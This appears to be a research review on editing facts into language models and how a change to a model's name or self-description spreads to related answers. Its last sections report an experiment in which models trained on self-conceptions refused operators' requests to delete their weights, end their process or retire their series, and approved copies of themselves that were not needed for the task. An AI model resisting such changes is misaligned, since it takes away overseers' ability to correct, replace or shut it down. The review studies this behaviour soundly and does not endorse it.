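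In *EVEDIT*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) call the beliefs that stay fixed during an edit the deduction anchor. The edit should change whatever follows from the anchor and the new fact together. If the anchor is empty, only rewordings of the new fact follow. If it contains every belief that doesn't contradict the new fact on its own, those beliefs can still contradict it in combination, as with Claude. Liu and colleagues argue that RippleEdits implicitly relies on this second assumption. They also tested language models by telling them in a prompt that one city was near another in a different country, then asking which country the first city was in. The models became less certain of an answer they had known, and the drop appeared larger in models that reason better. Some loss of certainty is reasonable, since the statement leaves open which city is in an unexpected place.

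Two models that give identical answers before an edit can correctly give different answers after it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) illustrates this with two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe that a party will support a proposal and that one of its members will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes the member will vote for the proposal if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will not support it, Abe still expects the member to vote for it, but Bob expects the member not to.

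The same can happen with a model's name. One model might hold "my name is Qwen" and "Alibaba Cloud made me" as separate facts. Another might believe that its name is Qwen and that this is true exactly when Alibaba Cloud made it. After an edit changes the name, the first model still believes Alibaba Cloud made it, while the second has to give that belief up. Each response is consistent with what that model believed. Before the edit, testers could tell the two models apart only by asking what would follow if the name were different.

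Belief revision theory also distinguishes learning that an old belief was wrong from learning that the world has changed. Suppose you know that a table holds either a book or a magazine, but not both. If someone tells you it holds a book, you can conclude that there is no magazine. If they tell you they have just put a book there, you can't, because the magazine may already have been there. For a model, "your name is now Deep Qwen" reports a change. "Qwen" remains a true answer about the past, and the change gives the model no reason to doubt what it believes about its creator. "You were never Qwen" corrects an error, which puts every belief that rested on the old name in doubt. The pairs in the Deep Qwen exercise show which name to prefer, but not whether the old one was ever correct.

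A model can also stay consistent while losing unrelated knowledge. The dominant formal theory of belief revision is AGM, named after its three founders' initials. Its standard rules allow an agent that learns something contrary to its beliefs to keep only the new belief and its logical consequences. A model could therefore satisfy these rules even if learning its new name made it forget all of geography. This is why locality has to be tested separately, and why some philosophers have added rules to AGM that protect beliefs irrelevant to the new one.

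One way to handle an ambiguous edit is to give each possibility a probability. Hase and colleagues did this in an artificial world based on Wikidata, a public database of facts, where a person's education makes some occupations more likely than others. After an edit to someone's education, a statistical model calculates how likely each occupation should now be. For a renamed model, the corresponding calculation is

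$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_{\text{readings}} P(\text{answer}\mid\text{reading})\,P(\text{reading})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 0.6 probability that Deep Qwen is a renamed model, 0.3 that it is another firm's derivative and 0.1 that it is a different model. Alibaba Cloud is the sole creator only if the model was renamed, so that answer has a probability of about 0.6. Both the renamed model and the derivative have half a billion weights, so that answer has a probability of at least 0.9. The new name should therefore lower the model's confidence about its creator more than its confidence about its size. There are no agreed values for these probabilities, but a developer can make them unnecessary by stating how the new name came about.

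Hase and colleagues also point out that it can be unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. If a language model simulates many speakers, training it to say "I am Deep Qwen" might change what its usual assistant believes, or it might add a new character with that name. They further note that neither pretraining nor preference training requires a model to work new information into its existing beliefs. When related answers fail to change, the cause could be the editing method, the model's limited ability to keep beliefs consistent, or a tendency to reproduce training text instead of maintaining a single view of the world.

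### Coherent answers and true answers

A set of answers can fit together and still be false. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes coherence, which requires beliefs to fit with one another, from truth, the standard of correctness for each belief. You can imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant, but believing it is a mistake if you are not. Similarly, a model that handles only text can play a character that reads photographs, but if the model believes that it can read them, its belief is false.

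A developer can make some self-descriptions true by decision. If Alibaba Cloud officially renames its model, "I am Deep Qwen" becomes the correct answer. But renaming the model can't change its size or history. Preference training doesn't change the number of weights, and the knowledge cutoff and image input also stay the same, as with Alder. So the true answers about size, training data and image input are the same in all three columns of the table, even if a different model called Deep Qwen could coherently give other answers.

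Each answer therefore needs to be checked against both the model's other answers and the developer's records. If a renamed model claimed Claude's maker and abilities along with its name, its answers would fit together but contradict the records. A Qwen model that says it is Claude, that Alibaba Cloud made it and that it handles only text is right about its maker and abilities. But its answers conflict with its knowledge that Anthropic makes Claude, unless it can explain why it shares a name with Anthropic's model.

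Accuracy and consistency can also vary independently when a model answers the same kind of question many times. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) scores models' identity reports by how many name the true developer and by how many distinct groups the reports fall into. A model that always names the same wrong company would score badly on accuracy and well on consistency. But the number of groups doesn't show whether a model's answers to different questions agree, so it can't replace checking whether the creator a model names matches the home country it gives for that creator.

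Hofweber and colleagues argue that norms of rationality may not apply to a model that has only learned to predict text, just as they don't apply to a toaster. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers could give a model beliefs that are subject to these norms. Identity training has a weaker connection to truth, because it rewards a name that a developer chose. The tests do not depend on whether the norms apply, because a user has no good reason to rely on either answer if a model names two different creators.

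### When "I don't know" is the right answer

A model with a new name might respond to the uncertainty by saying that it doesn't know who made it. The AGM theory of belief revision allows for this response. In AGM, accepting a new belief has two steps, removing whatever conflicts with it and then adding it. Removal on its own is called contraction. If an edit gives a model good reason to stop believing that Alibaba Cloud made it, but doesn't indicate who did, the model should drop that belief without replacing it.

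Benchmarks differ in how they score replies such as "I don't know". Cohen and colleagues count an answer such as "unknown" as a failure, because their tests always have an expected answer. Liu and colleagues include a question for each edit that the available information cannot settle, and treat "I don't know" as correct. They also fine-tuned a model to give this reply where appropriate. In their question-answering test, the model identified only 32 per cent of the undecidable questions, and about 70 per cent of its "I don't know" replies were to questions that did have an answer. Such replies are therefore weak evidence that a model has worked out which questions an edit leaves open.

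"I don't know" is a good answer wherever the table's entry is "Open". It is also a reasonable answer from a derivative about its creator if it has no information about which firm fine-tuned it. Under the renamed reading, it is a poor answer about size if the model gave the correct size before, because a new name doesn't justify losing that information. Contraction should remove as few beliefs as possible, and losing a true answer counts against locality even if nothing false replaces it.

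An "I don't know" reply also has to fit with the model's other answers. A model that doesn't know its creator should not confidently name the creator's home country, but it should still know that Anthropic makes Claude. If it answers "I don't know" to everything, it avoids contradictions but loses knowledge that the edit gave it no reason to doubt. Developers can also train the reply directly, as in the Marin data for facts left unstated, so testers need to ask about facts for which the training set contained no such reply.

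## What editing ordinary facts shows about related facts

Most of the evidence on whether an edit carries over to related facts comes from editing facts about people, places and companies. Wikidata records how these facts depend on each other, so researchers can work out in advance which answers an edit should change. Edited models usually give the new answer when asked directly, but they often fail to use it in other questions that depend on it.

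### How ROME rewrites a single fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact by altering one matrix of weights. Several later methods build on ROME. In the paper's example, the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is its city, and the edit replaces the object "Seattle" with "Paris".

A GPT-style model passes text through a stack of layers. Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates in two ways. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's state separately.

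To find out which of these components matter for recalling a fact, Meng and colleagues ran the model three times on the same prompt. In the first run, they stored all the hidden states without changing anything. In the second, they added random noise to the subject's name, which usually spoiled the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one hidden state from the first run, then measured how much of the correct answer's probability this recovered. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The MLPs contributed most of the effect at this position.

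Meng and colleagues therefore treat one matrix in a middle-layer MLP, $W$, as a lookup table. A key $k$ represents the subject, and the output $Wk$ carries what the model recalls about it. They compute the Space Needle's key, $k_*$, by averaging over 50 short random texts that end with its name. They then search for an output $v_*$ that makes "Paris" likely while barely changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The edit is

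$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. For the Space Needle, the new matrix gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$\hat Wk-Wk=\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}\,(v_*-Wk_*)$$

The fraction of the change that a key receives is 1 for the edited key and close to 0 for a key that has little in common with it. A key with a fraction of 0.3 receives 30 per cent of the change, whether or not the new fact logically requires any change there. The formula does not account for what follows from the new fact, such as which country the Space Needle is now in.

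In GPT-2 XL, edits carried over best to rewordings when they were made at about the 18th layer, within the range that tracing had identified. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the default is to edit layer 6. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports "surprising differences" between where tracing locates facts and where editing works. So a successful edit in one layer is weak evidence that the model originally stored the fact there.

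ROME did very well on the usual tests. Meng and colleagues used it to make 7,500 false edits to GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new object became more likely than the old one in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent of rewordings. For similar subjects whose correct object was still the old one, the old object was more likely in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer also made the new object more likely in 100 per cent of cases, but the old object was more likely in only 40.4 per cent of cases with similar subjects.

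After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote in a longer answer that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. A career in medicine makes this more plausible but does not imply it. Meng and colleagues warn that edited models produce plausible new claims that have no basis in evidence.

### What happened to related facts

Cohen and colleagues built their RippleEdits benchmark from 4,000 Wikidata edits. Half are recent facts that an older model would not know, and the rest are false, with 1,000 about random subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. They scored an edit only if the model gave the new answer when asked directly, and they used only test questions whose necessary facts it had known before the edit. A low score therefore could not be due to a failed edit or missing knowledge.

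The tests covered ROME and two other methods that change weights. MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once, while MEND uses a second network to turn gradients into edits. Average accuracy on the related questions ranged from 38 to 66 per cent, depending on the model and the method. Accuracy was at least 86.8 per cent in every setting on questions that used another name for the same subject. The edits often changed other facts about the subject that should have stayed the same. In GPT-2 XL, the three methods preserved only 34 to 39 per cent of these facts.

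Cohen and colleagues also examined samples of 200 wrong answers. After ROME edits, only 20 to 27 per cent of these were the model's old answers. The rest were replies such as "unknown", different wrong answers or unrelated text. The edits did affect related facts, but often not in the way that logic required.

They then left the weights unchanged and put the edit in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". On average, this beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points with GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, and by 29 with the smaller LLaMA. But Zhao and colleagues found that with GPT-J, the same kind of prompt scored 26.1 per cent on RippleEdits, while ROME scored 48.4. When they added five worked examples of multi-step reasoning to the prompt, Vicuna-7B, a chat model, reached 87.3 per cent on a second benchmark, MQuAKE, where ROME scored 12.2. The examples came from MQuAKE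 itself, which may have helped.

In *MQuAKE*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested more distant consequences of edits. They took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, changed at least one fact, and asked about the end of the chain. In one case, they changed the creator of the film character WALL-E from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, whose employer is the University of Glasgow, and moved the university's headquarters to Beijing. After both edits, the employer of WALL-E's creator should be headquartered in Beijing instead of Emeryville. They used only chains whose original facts GPT-J could recall. They asked each question in three wordings and counted the model as correct if it answered at least one correctly.

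The table gives their results for GPT-J in per cent. "Written reasoning" means the prompt encouraged the model to write out the intermediate steps.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every fact recalled | Multi-hop questions | Multi-hop with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
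| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

MEMIT recalled the most facts but did no better than ROME on multi-hop questions. On a separate set of real changes, such as a new head of government, the model edited with ROME recalled every edited fact but answered only 0.3 per cent of multi-hop questions correctly. Having the model write out its steps raised this to 11.3 per cent.

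Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, stores the edits as sentences outside the model. The model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each, and checks each answer against the most relevant stored edit. This raised GPT-J's accuracy with written reasoning to 38.9 per cent. Accuracy fell to 14.2 per cent when the store held the edits for 3,000 chains, because the right edit became harder to retrieve.

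### The score that free combination would give

Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, it answers both correctly in $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ of cases. A model that could always combine the two facts would then score about 81 per cent on the two-hop question. Without independence, the score would still be between 80 and 90 per cent, because the model gets each question wrong only 10 per cent of the time. Missing facts alone therefore cannot explain a score of 30 per cent.

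In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) made this comparison on three newer models with 7 to 8 billion weights. After fine-tuning, the models recalled the new fact 97 to 100 per cent of the time, and they already knew the second fact in 86 to 91 per cent of cases. If they could always combine the two facts when they knew both, they would score roughly 83 to 91 per cent, but they scored about 30 per cent when they had to answer without writing out any steps.

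Editing explains only part of this shortfall. The unedited models scored only slightly above 50 per cent on the same chains with their original facts. They are poor at combining facts without writing out their reasoning, and learning one of the facts through fine-tuning makes them worse. A fair test of an identity edit therefore needs the same two-hop questions before and after training, so that the model's existing weakness at combining facts does not count against the edit.

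The general weakness persists in much larger models. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) used the ImplicitHop benchmark to test models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with written reasoning turned off. They used only chains of Wikidata facts that each model could recall one at a time, so a model that could freely combine the facts would score nearly 100 per cent. From memory, the models answered 37 to 64 per cent of two-hop questions and at most 12 per cent of four-hop questions. When the prompt stated the facts, with invented names and 16 irrelevant chains mixed in, every model answered all the two-hop questions correctly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) found that general pretraining only begins to produce two-hop reasoning without written steps in models with 8 billion weights trained on a trillion tokens.

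This helps explain why an edit in the prompt can work better than an edit in the weights. A fact in the prompt is available to attention at every later token, while the model has to recall a fact in its weights at the right moment and in a usable form. Research reviewed in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that models often recall the intermediate fact correctly but fail to use it in later layers.

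Shi traces the extra errors from fine-tuning to the same point. If a model is trained to say that a woman is a citizen of Japan and is then asked who is head of state of her country, it has to represent "her country" as Japan before it can find the head of state. Fine-tuning taught the models to say "Japan" but left their internal state for "her country" about as far from Japan as before. When Shi replaced that state with the one the original model has when it reads the new country's name, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions rose from 21–28 per cent to 54–55 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. The fine-tuned models could still perform the second step, but they were performing it on the wrong country.

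### Gradient similarity and its odd cases

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, note that direct edits typically succeed more than 90 per cent of the time, while success on related facts rarely exceeds 50 per cent. They propose that an edit spreads between facts that depend on the weights in similar ways, whether or not the facts are logically connected. For a fact $x$ and a related fact $y$, with questions $q$ and answers $a$, their measure is

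$$\text{GradSim}(x,y)=\cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x\mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y\mid q_y)\big)$$

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. As with DPO, if two answers have similar gradients, a small training step that raises or lowers the probability of one does the same to the other.

ROME and MEMIT don't simply take small gradient steps, so gradient similarity might not predict how their edits spread. Qin and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B. They found correlations as high as 0.85 between gradient similarity and success on facts that should change, but no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same. They stress that they did not show that similarity causes an edit to spread.

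Three kinds of failure illustrate the account. In their example, an edit changes the actor Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria.

The first failure involves negation. When asked to complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of", the edited models still answered "Syria". The gradients for the original sentence and its negation were very similar, so the edit raised the probability of "Syria" in both, although logic requires the two probabilities to move in opposite directions. This high similarity contradicts the abstract, which associates all three failures with very low similarity.

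Qin and colleagues use the term "over-rippling" for cases where an edited model wrongly gives the new fact as the answer to a related question. For example, the model answers "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. The answer should be "Arabic", but "Syria" had a much higher gradient similarity to the edited fact. Shi found the same kind of error in newer models, where between 25 and 56 per cent of wrong two-hop answers repeated the new fact, such as "Japan" when the question asked for a head of state.

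Edits can also fail to spread between languages, even when the questions ask for the same fact. Qin and colleagues edited Baichuan, a bilingual model, in either English or Chinese and asked about the fact in the other language. Accuracy was low, and most gradient similarities were close to zero.

### Editing the consequences as well

If a model doesn't infer the consequences of an edit, the editing method can add them. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) collects rules from Wikidata, such as the rule that a person's mother is the spouse of their father, and discards those that a language model rates as unreliable. When an edit gives someone a new father, ChainEdit queries the model for that man's spouse and then edits the model to give her as the person's mother.

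Adding this to MEMIT in Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised the score on RippleEdits' logical generalization test from 18.6 to 58.7 per cent. Success on the original edits fell from 99.8 to 90.0 per cent, because MEMIT works less well when it makes several edits to one subject at once. A modified version avoided most of that loss.

The results without ChainEdit are more relevant to a renamed model. Dong and colleagues tested ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Models trained with either method learned almost every new fact but scored only 16 to 24 per cent on logical generalization. A MEMIT variant scored 19.5 per cent, and restricting the test to questions whose intermediate facts the model knew hardly changed that score, so the model was failing to make the inference.

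ChainEdit supplies the results of that inference, so a high score with it does not show that the model can infer consequences itself. Its rules are also ambiguous in some cases. For example, if two people become siblings, the rules allow either to acquire the other's father.

Huang and colleagues measured success with a positive ripple rate and damage with a negative one, and found that earlier editing methods did badly on both. On average, five methods applied to GPT-J changed 62.5 per cent of the facts that should have changed, but lost 64.7 per cent of the facts that should have stayed the same. Damage was greater where many facts to be preserved lay close together inside the model.

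Their method, Joint Neighborhood Optimization, plans both kinds of fact together before changing any weights. For each fact $i$ that should change, it looks for an output $v_i$ that minimises

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^*\mid v_i)+\alpha\sum_i(1+d_i)\lVert v_i-Wk_i\rVert^2+\beta\sum_{i<j}s_{ij}\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2$$

The first term rewards the intended new answer, $o_i^*$. The second limits how far each output moves from its current value, $Wk_i$. This limit is stricter when $d_i$ is large, meaning that the fact's key resembles that of a fact to be preserved. The third keeps outputs close together when their keys are similar (large $s_{ij}$), because one matrix cannot easily send nearly identical keys to very different outputs. The settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the last two terms. A final check cancels the edit if the planned outputs don't produce the intended answers.

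On Llama-3-8B, the method reached 72.1 per cent on logical generalization, compared with 63.1 for the best alternative. It preserved 72.4 per cent of other facts about the subject, compared with 58.7. Without the second term, preservation fell to 56.1 per cent, and without the third, logical generalization fell to 61.2. The method's success rate on the original edits was slightly lower, at 96.2 per cent compared with about 99. Because Huang and colleagues gave the competing methods the same neighbouring facts to edit, these scores are not comparable with those in *ChainEdit*.

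Shi's method, LEGIBLE, needs no rules or list of consequences. During fine-tuning, it adds a loss that makes the model's internal state for a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of" the edited person match its state for "Japan". A second loss keeps the model's state for the same phrase unchanged when the phrase is about other people. Two-hop accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to between 62 and 71 per cent, higher than the unedited models achieved with their original facts. In Qwen2.5-7B, LEGIBLE also preserved 66 per cent of facts of the same kind about other people, compared with 42 per cent for plain fine-tuning. LEGIBLE uses no multi-hop examples, so its results are better evidence than ChainEdit's that a model can reason with a newly trained fact.

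### The reversal curse

A model trained on "A is B" may fail to learn "B is A". Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023, but Meng and colleagues had already reported something similar in their work on ROME. They reported that models store "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" and "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately, so changing both takes two edits.

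The shorthand "B is A" can mislead, because swapping A and B in a sentence can make it false. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test by a relation and its inverse. If A is the parent of B, the model should conclude that B is the child of A, not that B is the parent of A.

By 2026, researchers had several ways to reduce the problem. The same paper finds that the problem is less severe in masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words instead of always writing from left to right. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) reports a remedy for ordinary left-to-right models.

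A model can get better at answering reversed questions without linking the two directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods that hide parts of a sentence and make the model restore them. These methods helped only when training explicitly required the model to predict the first item, A. The model's internal representations were consistent with two separate entries, one for each direction. As with ChainEdit, the model had learned the second answer from training instead of deriving it from the first.

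### From ordinary facts to "I"

These results give reasons not to infer much from a renamed model's direct answers. A model that always says "I am Deep Qwen" may still fail when asked which letter its name begins with, since that question uses the name as an intermediate fact. It may answer "Deep Qwen" when asked for its maker, which would be over-rippling. Because of the reversal curse, it may also fail to identify itself when asked who Deep Qwen is. If the aim is only consistent answers in one product, stating the name in the system prompt may work better than training the model to use it.

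However, "I" and "you" differ from the subjects in these experiments because their meaning depends on the surrounding conversation. ROME identifies a subject by the last token of its name. In "Who are you?", that token is "you", which in most training text refers to someone other than the assistant, so an edit tied to the word could affect many unrelated sentences. Fine-tuning doesn't require choosing a subject token, but it still changes weights that the model uses to process those sentences.

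An assistant may also have seen an unusual number of examples about itself, as with the Marin Community's identity data. The nearest equivalent in RippleEdits is a popular subject. When Cohen and colleagues used ROME on GPT-J, logical generalization was 53.8 per cent for random subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones. They suggest that popular subjects have more related facts to update. Across methods on GPT-2 XL, edits to popular subjects better preserved the other correct answers to the edited relation, such as a person's existing siblings. This suggests that an assistant's belief about who made it might survive a change of name. But Huang and colleagues found more damage where preserved facts lie close together, as an assistant's facts about itself may well do. The two findings suggest different outcomes for an assistant, and neither study included a model's facts about itself.

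The form of the training matters too. Shi fine-tuned on a statement of each fact and six paraphrases, while an identity edit may use hundreds of chat answers, which often give the name before the maker. Once a model has written "I am Claude", the name is part of the text it is continuing, and Detkov and colleagues found that models combine facts far more reliably when the facts appear in the text. The model might then use the link from Claude to Anthropic even if training never changed what it recalls about its own maker. If so, a Qwen model renamed Claude could name Anthropic in a full introduction and Alibaba Cloud when asked for its maker in one or two words.

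## What follows when a new self-description is trained in

To test directly how far a name change spreads, researchers could train a model on a new name and nothing else, then compare its answers before and after about its creator, abilities, training cutoff and training history. As of December 2026, no research paper appears to have done this, though developers may have run such tests without publishing them. The Deep Qwen exercise comes close, but its demonstration includes only one question about the developer. For now, the evidence comes from experiments that linked a chatbot's name to other facts or changed a different part of a model's self-description.

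### The nearest experiments on names and makers

Developers who give a model an identity tend to train the name and the maker together. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes teaching a model to present itself as Beam, a helpful assistant trained by Reflection. Half of the SFT examples used Beam's default system prompt and half used a generic one. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for keeping this identity, both when users asked about it and when they tried to change it. If Beam names Reflection as its maker, it is repeating what it was trained to say, so the answer doesn't show what training on the name alone would have done.

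Some measurements also combine a model's name and its maker. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, an answer to "Who are you?" counts as accurate if it contains either the correct name or the correct maker. Qwen2.5-32B would pass if it called itself Birch but named Alibaba as its maker, or if it called itself Qwen but named OpenAI. Most models gave less accurate and more varied answers after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice. Training on an unrelated subject can therefore disturb a model's identity, but this score cannot show whether the name and the maker change together.

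Two studies of fictitious chatbots tested such links more directly. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including the German-speaking Pangolin. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 behaved as described in 2 per cent of answers when the prompt named a chatbot. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, it did so in at most 6 per cent of answers. With 300 paraphrases instead, the figure was 17 per cent.

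In a harder version, some training statements said that an invented company, Latent AI, makes Pangolin, and the prompt named only the company, as in "Latent's AI assistant". The model had to connect the company to Pangolin and Pangolin to the behaviour, and the best model scored 9 per cent. Even small models could recite the descriptions, so they mainly had trouble using them. These models are old, and the test did not let them write out their reasoning.

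Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested the reverse, whether a model can infer its name from its behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of Pangolin and two other chatbots: Albatross, which answers yes-or-no questions wrongly, and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They then gave the model a conversation in which its earlier replies were in German, and asked for its name. It called itself Pangolin at least 84 per cent of the time, but it also did so 49 per cent of the time without any German replies. It failed to infer the other two names from the matching behaviour. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no clear ability to infer any of the names.

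In another experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven rounds to use more and more words beginning with vowels. It called itself Axolotl more often over the first two rounds, but the frequency then mostly declined. From the sixth round, it used the name less often than before the first round, even though its replies had become much more like Axolotl's.

An apparent link between a name and a personal history can also be misleading. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) examined a version of GPT-4.1 trained on individually harmless answers that together match Adolf Hitler's biography. Earlier work had found that such a model gives Hitler's name as its own, as if it had inferred the name from the life story. But Graham and colleagues found that the model was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when asked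 who it was. Their explanation is that the model brings up Hitler in almost any context and has no coherent persona.

Their results also show how much the scoring method matters. They asked another version of GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on insecure code, to say who it was and describe itself 20 times. A judge model sorted its answers into five incompatible identities, but found only one in the original GPT-4.1's answers. Yet a similarly trained model appeared largely intact when *Self-Modeling Interventions* scored it by keyword match and textual similarity.

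These experiments show that training can link a chatbot's name, its maker and its behaviour, but that models use those links unreliably. None of the experiments changed only the name of a model that already had a settled answer about its maker, so we can't infer from them how often Alder, renamed Birch, would still name Northgate as its maker.

### Five definitions of "I"

The most detailed study of what follows from a new self-description is Hao and Ho's *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (2026). They wrote five definitions of what the word "I" refers to, which they call self-conceptions, and trained models on them. The training did not address the models' names or makers.

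| Self-conception | What "I" refers to | Is an identical copy also "me"? | When "I" end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact set of trained weights | Yes | When no copy of those weights exists |
| Instance | This running process and its conversation | No | When this process ends |
| Family | The whole series of related models | Yes, as part of the same series | When the series has no members left |
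| Goal | The objective the model pursues | Yes | When no system pursues that objective |
| Preference | The model's stable preferences | Yes | When nothing has those preferences |

For each definition, Hao and Ho built 1,200 short dialogues from 100 handwritten questions and machine-generated rewordings. The questions covered what the model is, what else counts as the same individual, which changes it would survive and when it ends. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers. Claude Opus 5 then checked that none of them made claims about consciousness, or expressed or implied a preference, an intention or a value judgement. For example, an answer could state that the model ends when its weights are gone, but not that this would be bad.

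They trained five open-weight models on each definition separately, which produced 25 trained versions. The models were gpt-oss-120b, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. Each run used SFT with LoRA and took only 150 updates.

Hao and Ho then described situations the dialogues had never mentioned and asked the model to choose between a few options. They sampled most choices at least 64 times per version and varied the order of the options. A language model read each answer and recorded the choice.

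### Which losses the models refused

In the main test, an operator asks the model to approve a change that would end one attribute of its deployment. One proposal would replace the model's weights and delete all copies of the old ones. Another would end the running process and start a new one with the same weights. In every case, the alternative meets the team's requirements just as well.

Hao and Ho report that each version was more likely than the untrained models to refuse the change that would end what it identified with. They report increases of 45 percentage points (weights), 52 (instance), 27 (family), 8 (goal) and 24 (preference).

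These numbers do not match the rates listed for the individual models. The increase for preference is impossible, because the untrained models already refused to have their preferences replaced in 97 per cent of the answers that reached a decision. The table gives averages of the listed rates in per cent, and differences in percentage points.

| Self-conception | Untrained models | Version with this self-conception | Change | Average of the other four versions | Gap from the other versions | Reported increase |
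|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53 | 71 | +18 | 24 | +47 | +45 |
| Instance | 29 | 62 | +32 | 7 | +55 | +52 |
| Family | 39 | 82 | +43 | 58 | +24 | +27 |
| Goal | 69 | 69 | 0 | 62 | +8 | +8 |
| Preference | 97 | 91 | −6 | 67 | +24 | +24 |

Each reported increase is within three points of the gap between that version and the other four trained versions, so the increases probably measure that gap. Compared with the untrained models, refusals rose substantially for the weights, instance and family versions, stayed the same for goal and fell slightly for preference.

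The self-conceptions still had fairly selective effects, but often because they made models more willing to lose attributes they did not identify with. Each version faced four changes to such attributes, and in 14 of these 20 combinations it refused less often than the untrained models did. For example, the version trained to identify with its goal refused to have its weights deleted in 11 per cent of answers, compared with 53 per cent for the untrained models, while its refusals to have its goal replaced stayed at 69 per cent.

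There were exceptions. The instance and preference versions refused to let the whole model series be retired in 72 and 71 per cent of answers respectively, although neither identified with the series. The untrained models refused in 39 per cent. Both versions also refused to give up their goal more often than the goal version did.

The averages hide large differences between models. Before fine-tuning, gpt-oss reached a decision in only 9 of 64 answers about its weights and mostly declined to respond, so its starting rate is very uncertain. Gemma refused every proposal to end its process before fine-tuning. After it was fine-tuned to describe itself as that process, it refused only 22 per cent of the time, the opposite of the predicted effect.

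A second test gave clearer results for weights. The model had to choose and rank three of six packages to carry over to a new deployment. The weights version ranked its exact weights first in 90 per cent of answers on average, compared with 5 per cent for the untrained models, and the increase was large in all five models. But the preference version included its preferences among its three choices in 59 per cent of answers, the same as the untrained models.

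### Copies, replacements and successors

Hao and Ho then told each model about a second deployment that ran as a separate process with the same weights, memories, objective and preferences. They asked whether this deployment was the model itself or a different individual. In other tests, the model had to decide whether to let another deployment replace it, and whether to approve a new copy that would not help with the task. The table shows the average percentages.

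| Version | Says the copy is itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Approves copying itself | Approves copying an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 | 0 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 | 29 |
| Family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 | 19 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 | 16 |
| Preference | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 | 25 |
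| Instance | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 | 13 |

The instance version is a control. It was trained on the same number of dialogues, in the same format and on the same topics, but its definition allows only one "I". If any fine-tuning about identity made models regard their copies as themselves, the instance version would have done so too, but it never did. It also usually refused both kinds of replacement, since its process would end either way. The other four versions accepted replacement much more readily when an identical copy would take over.

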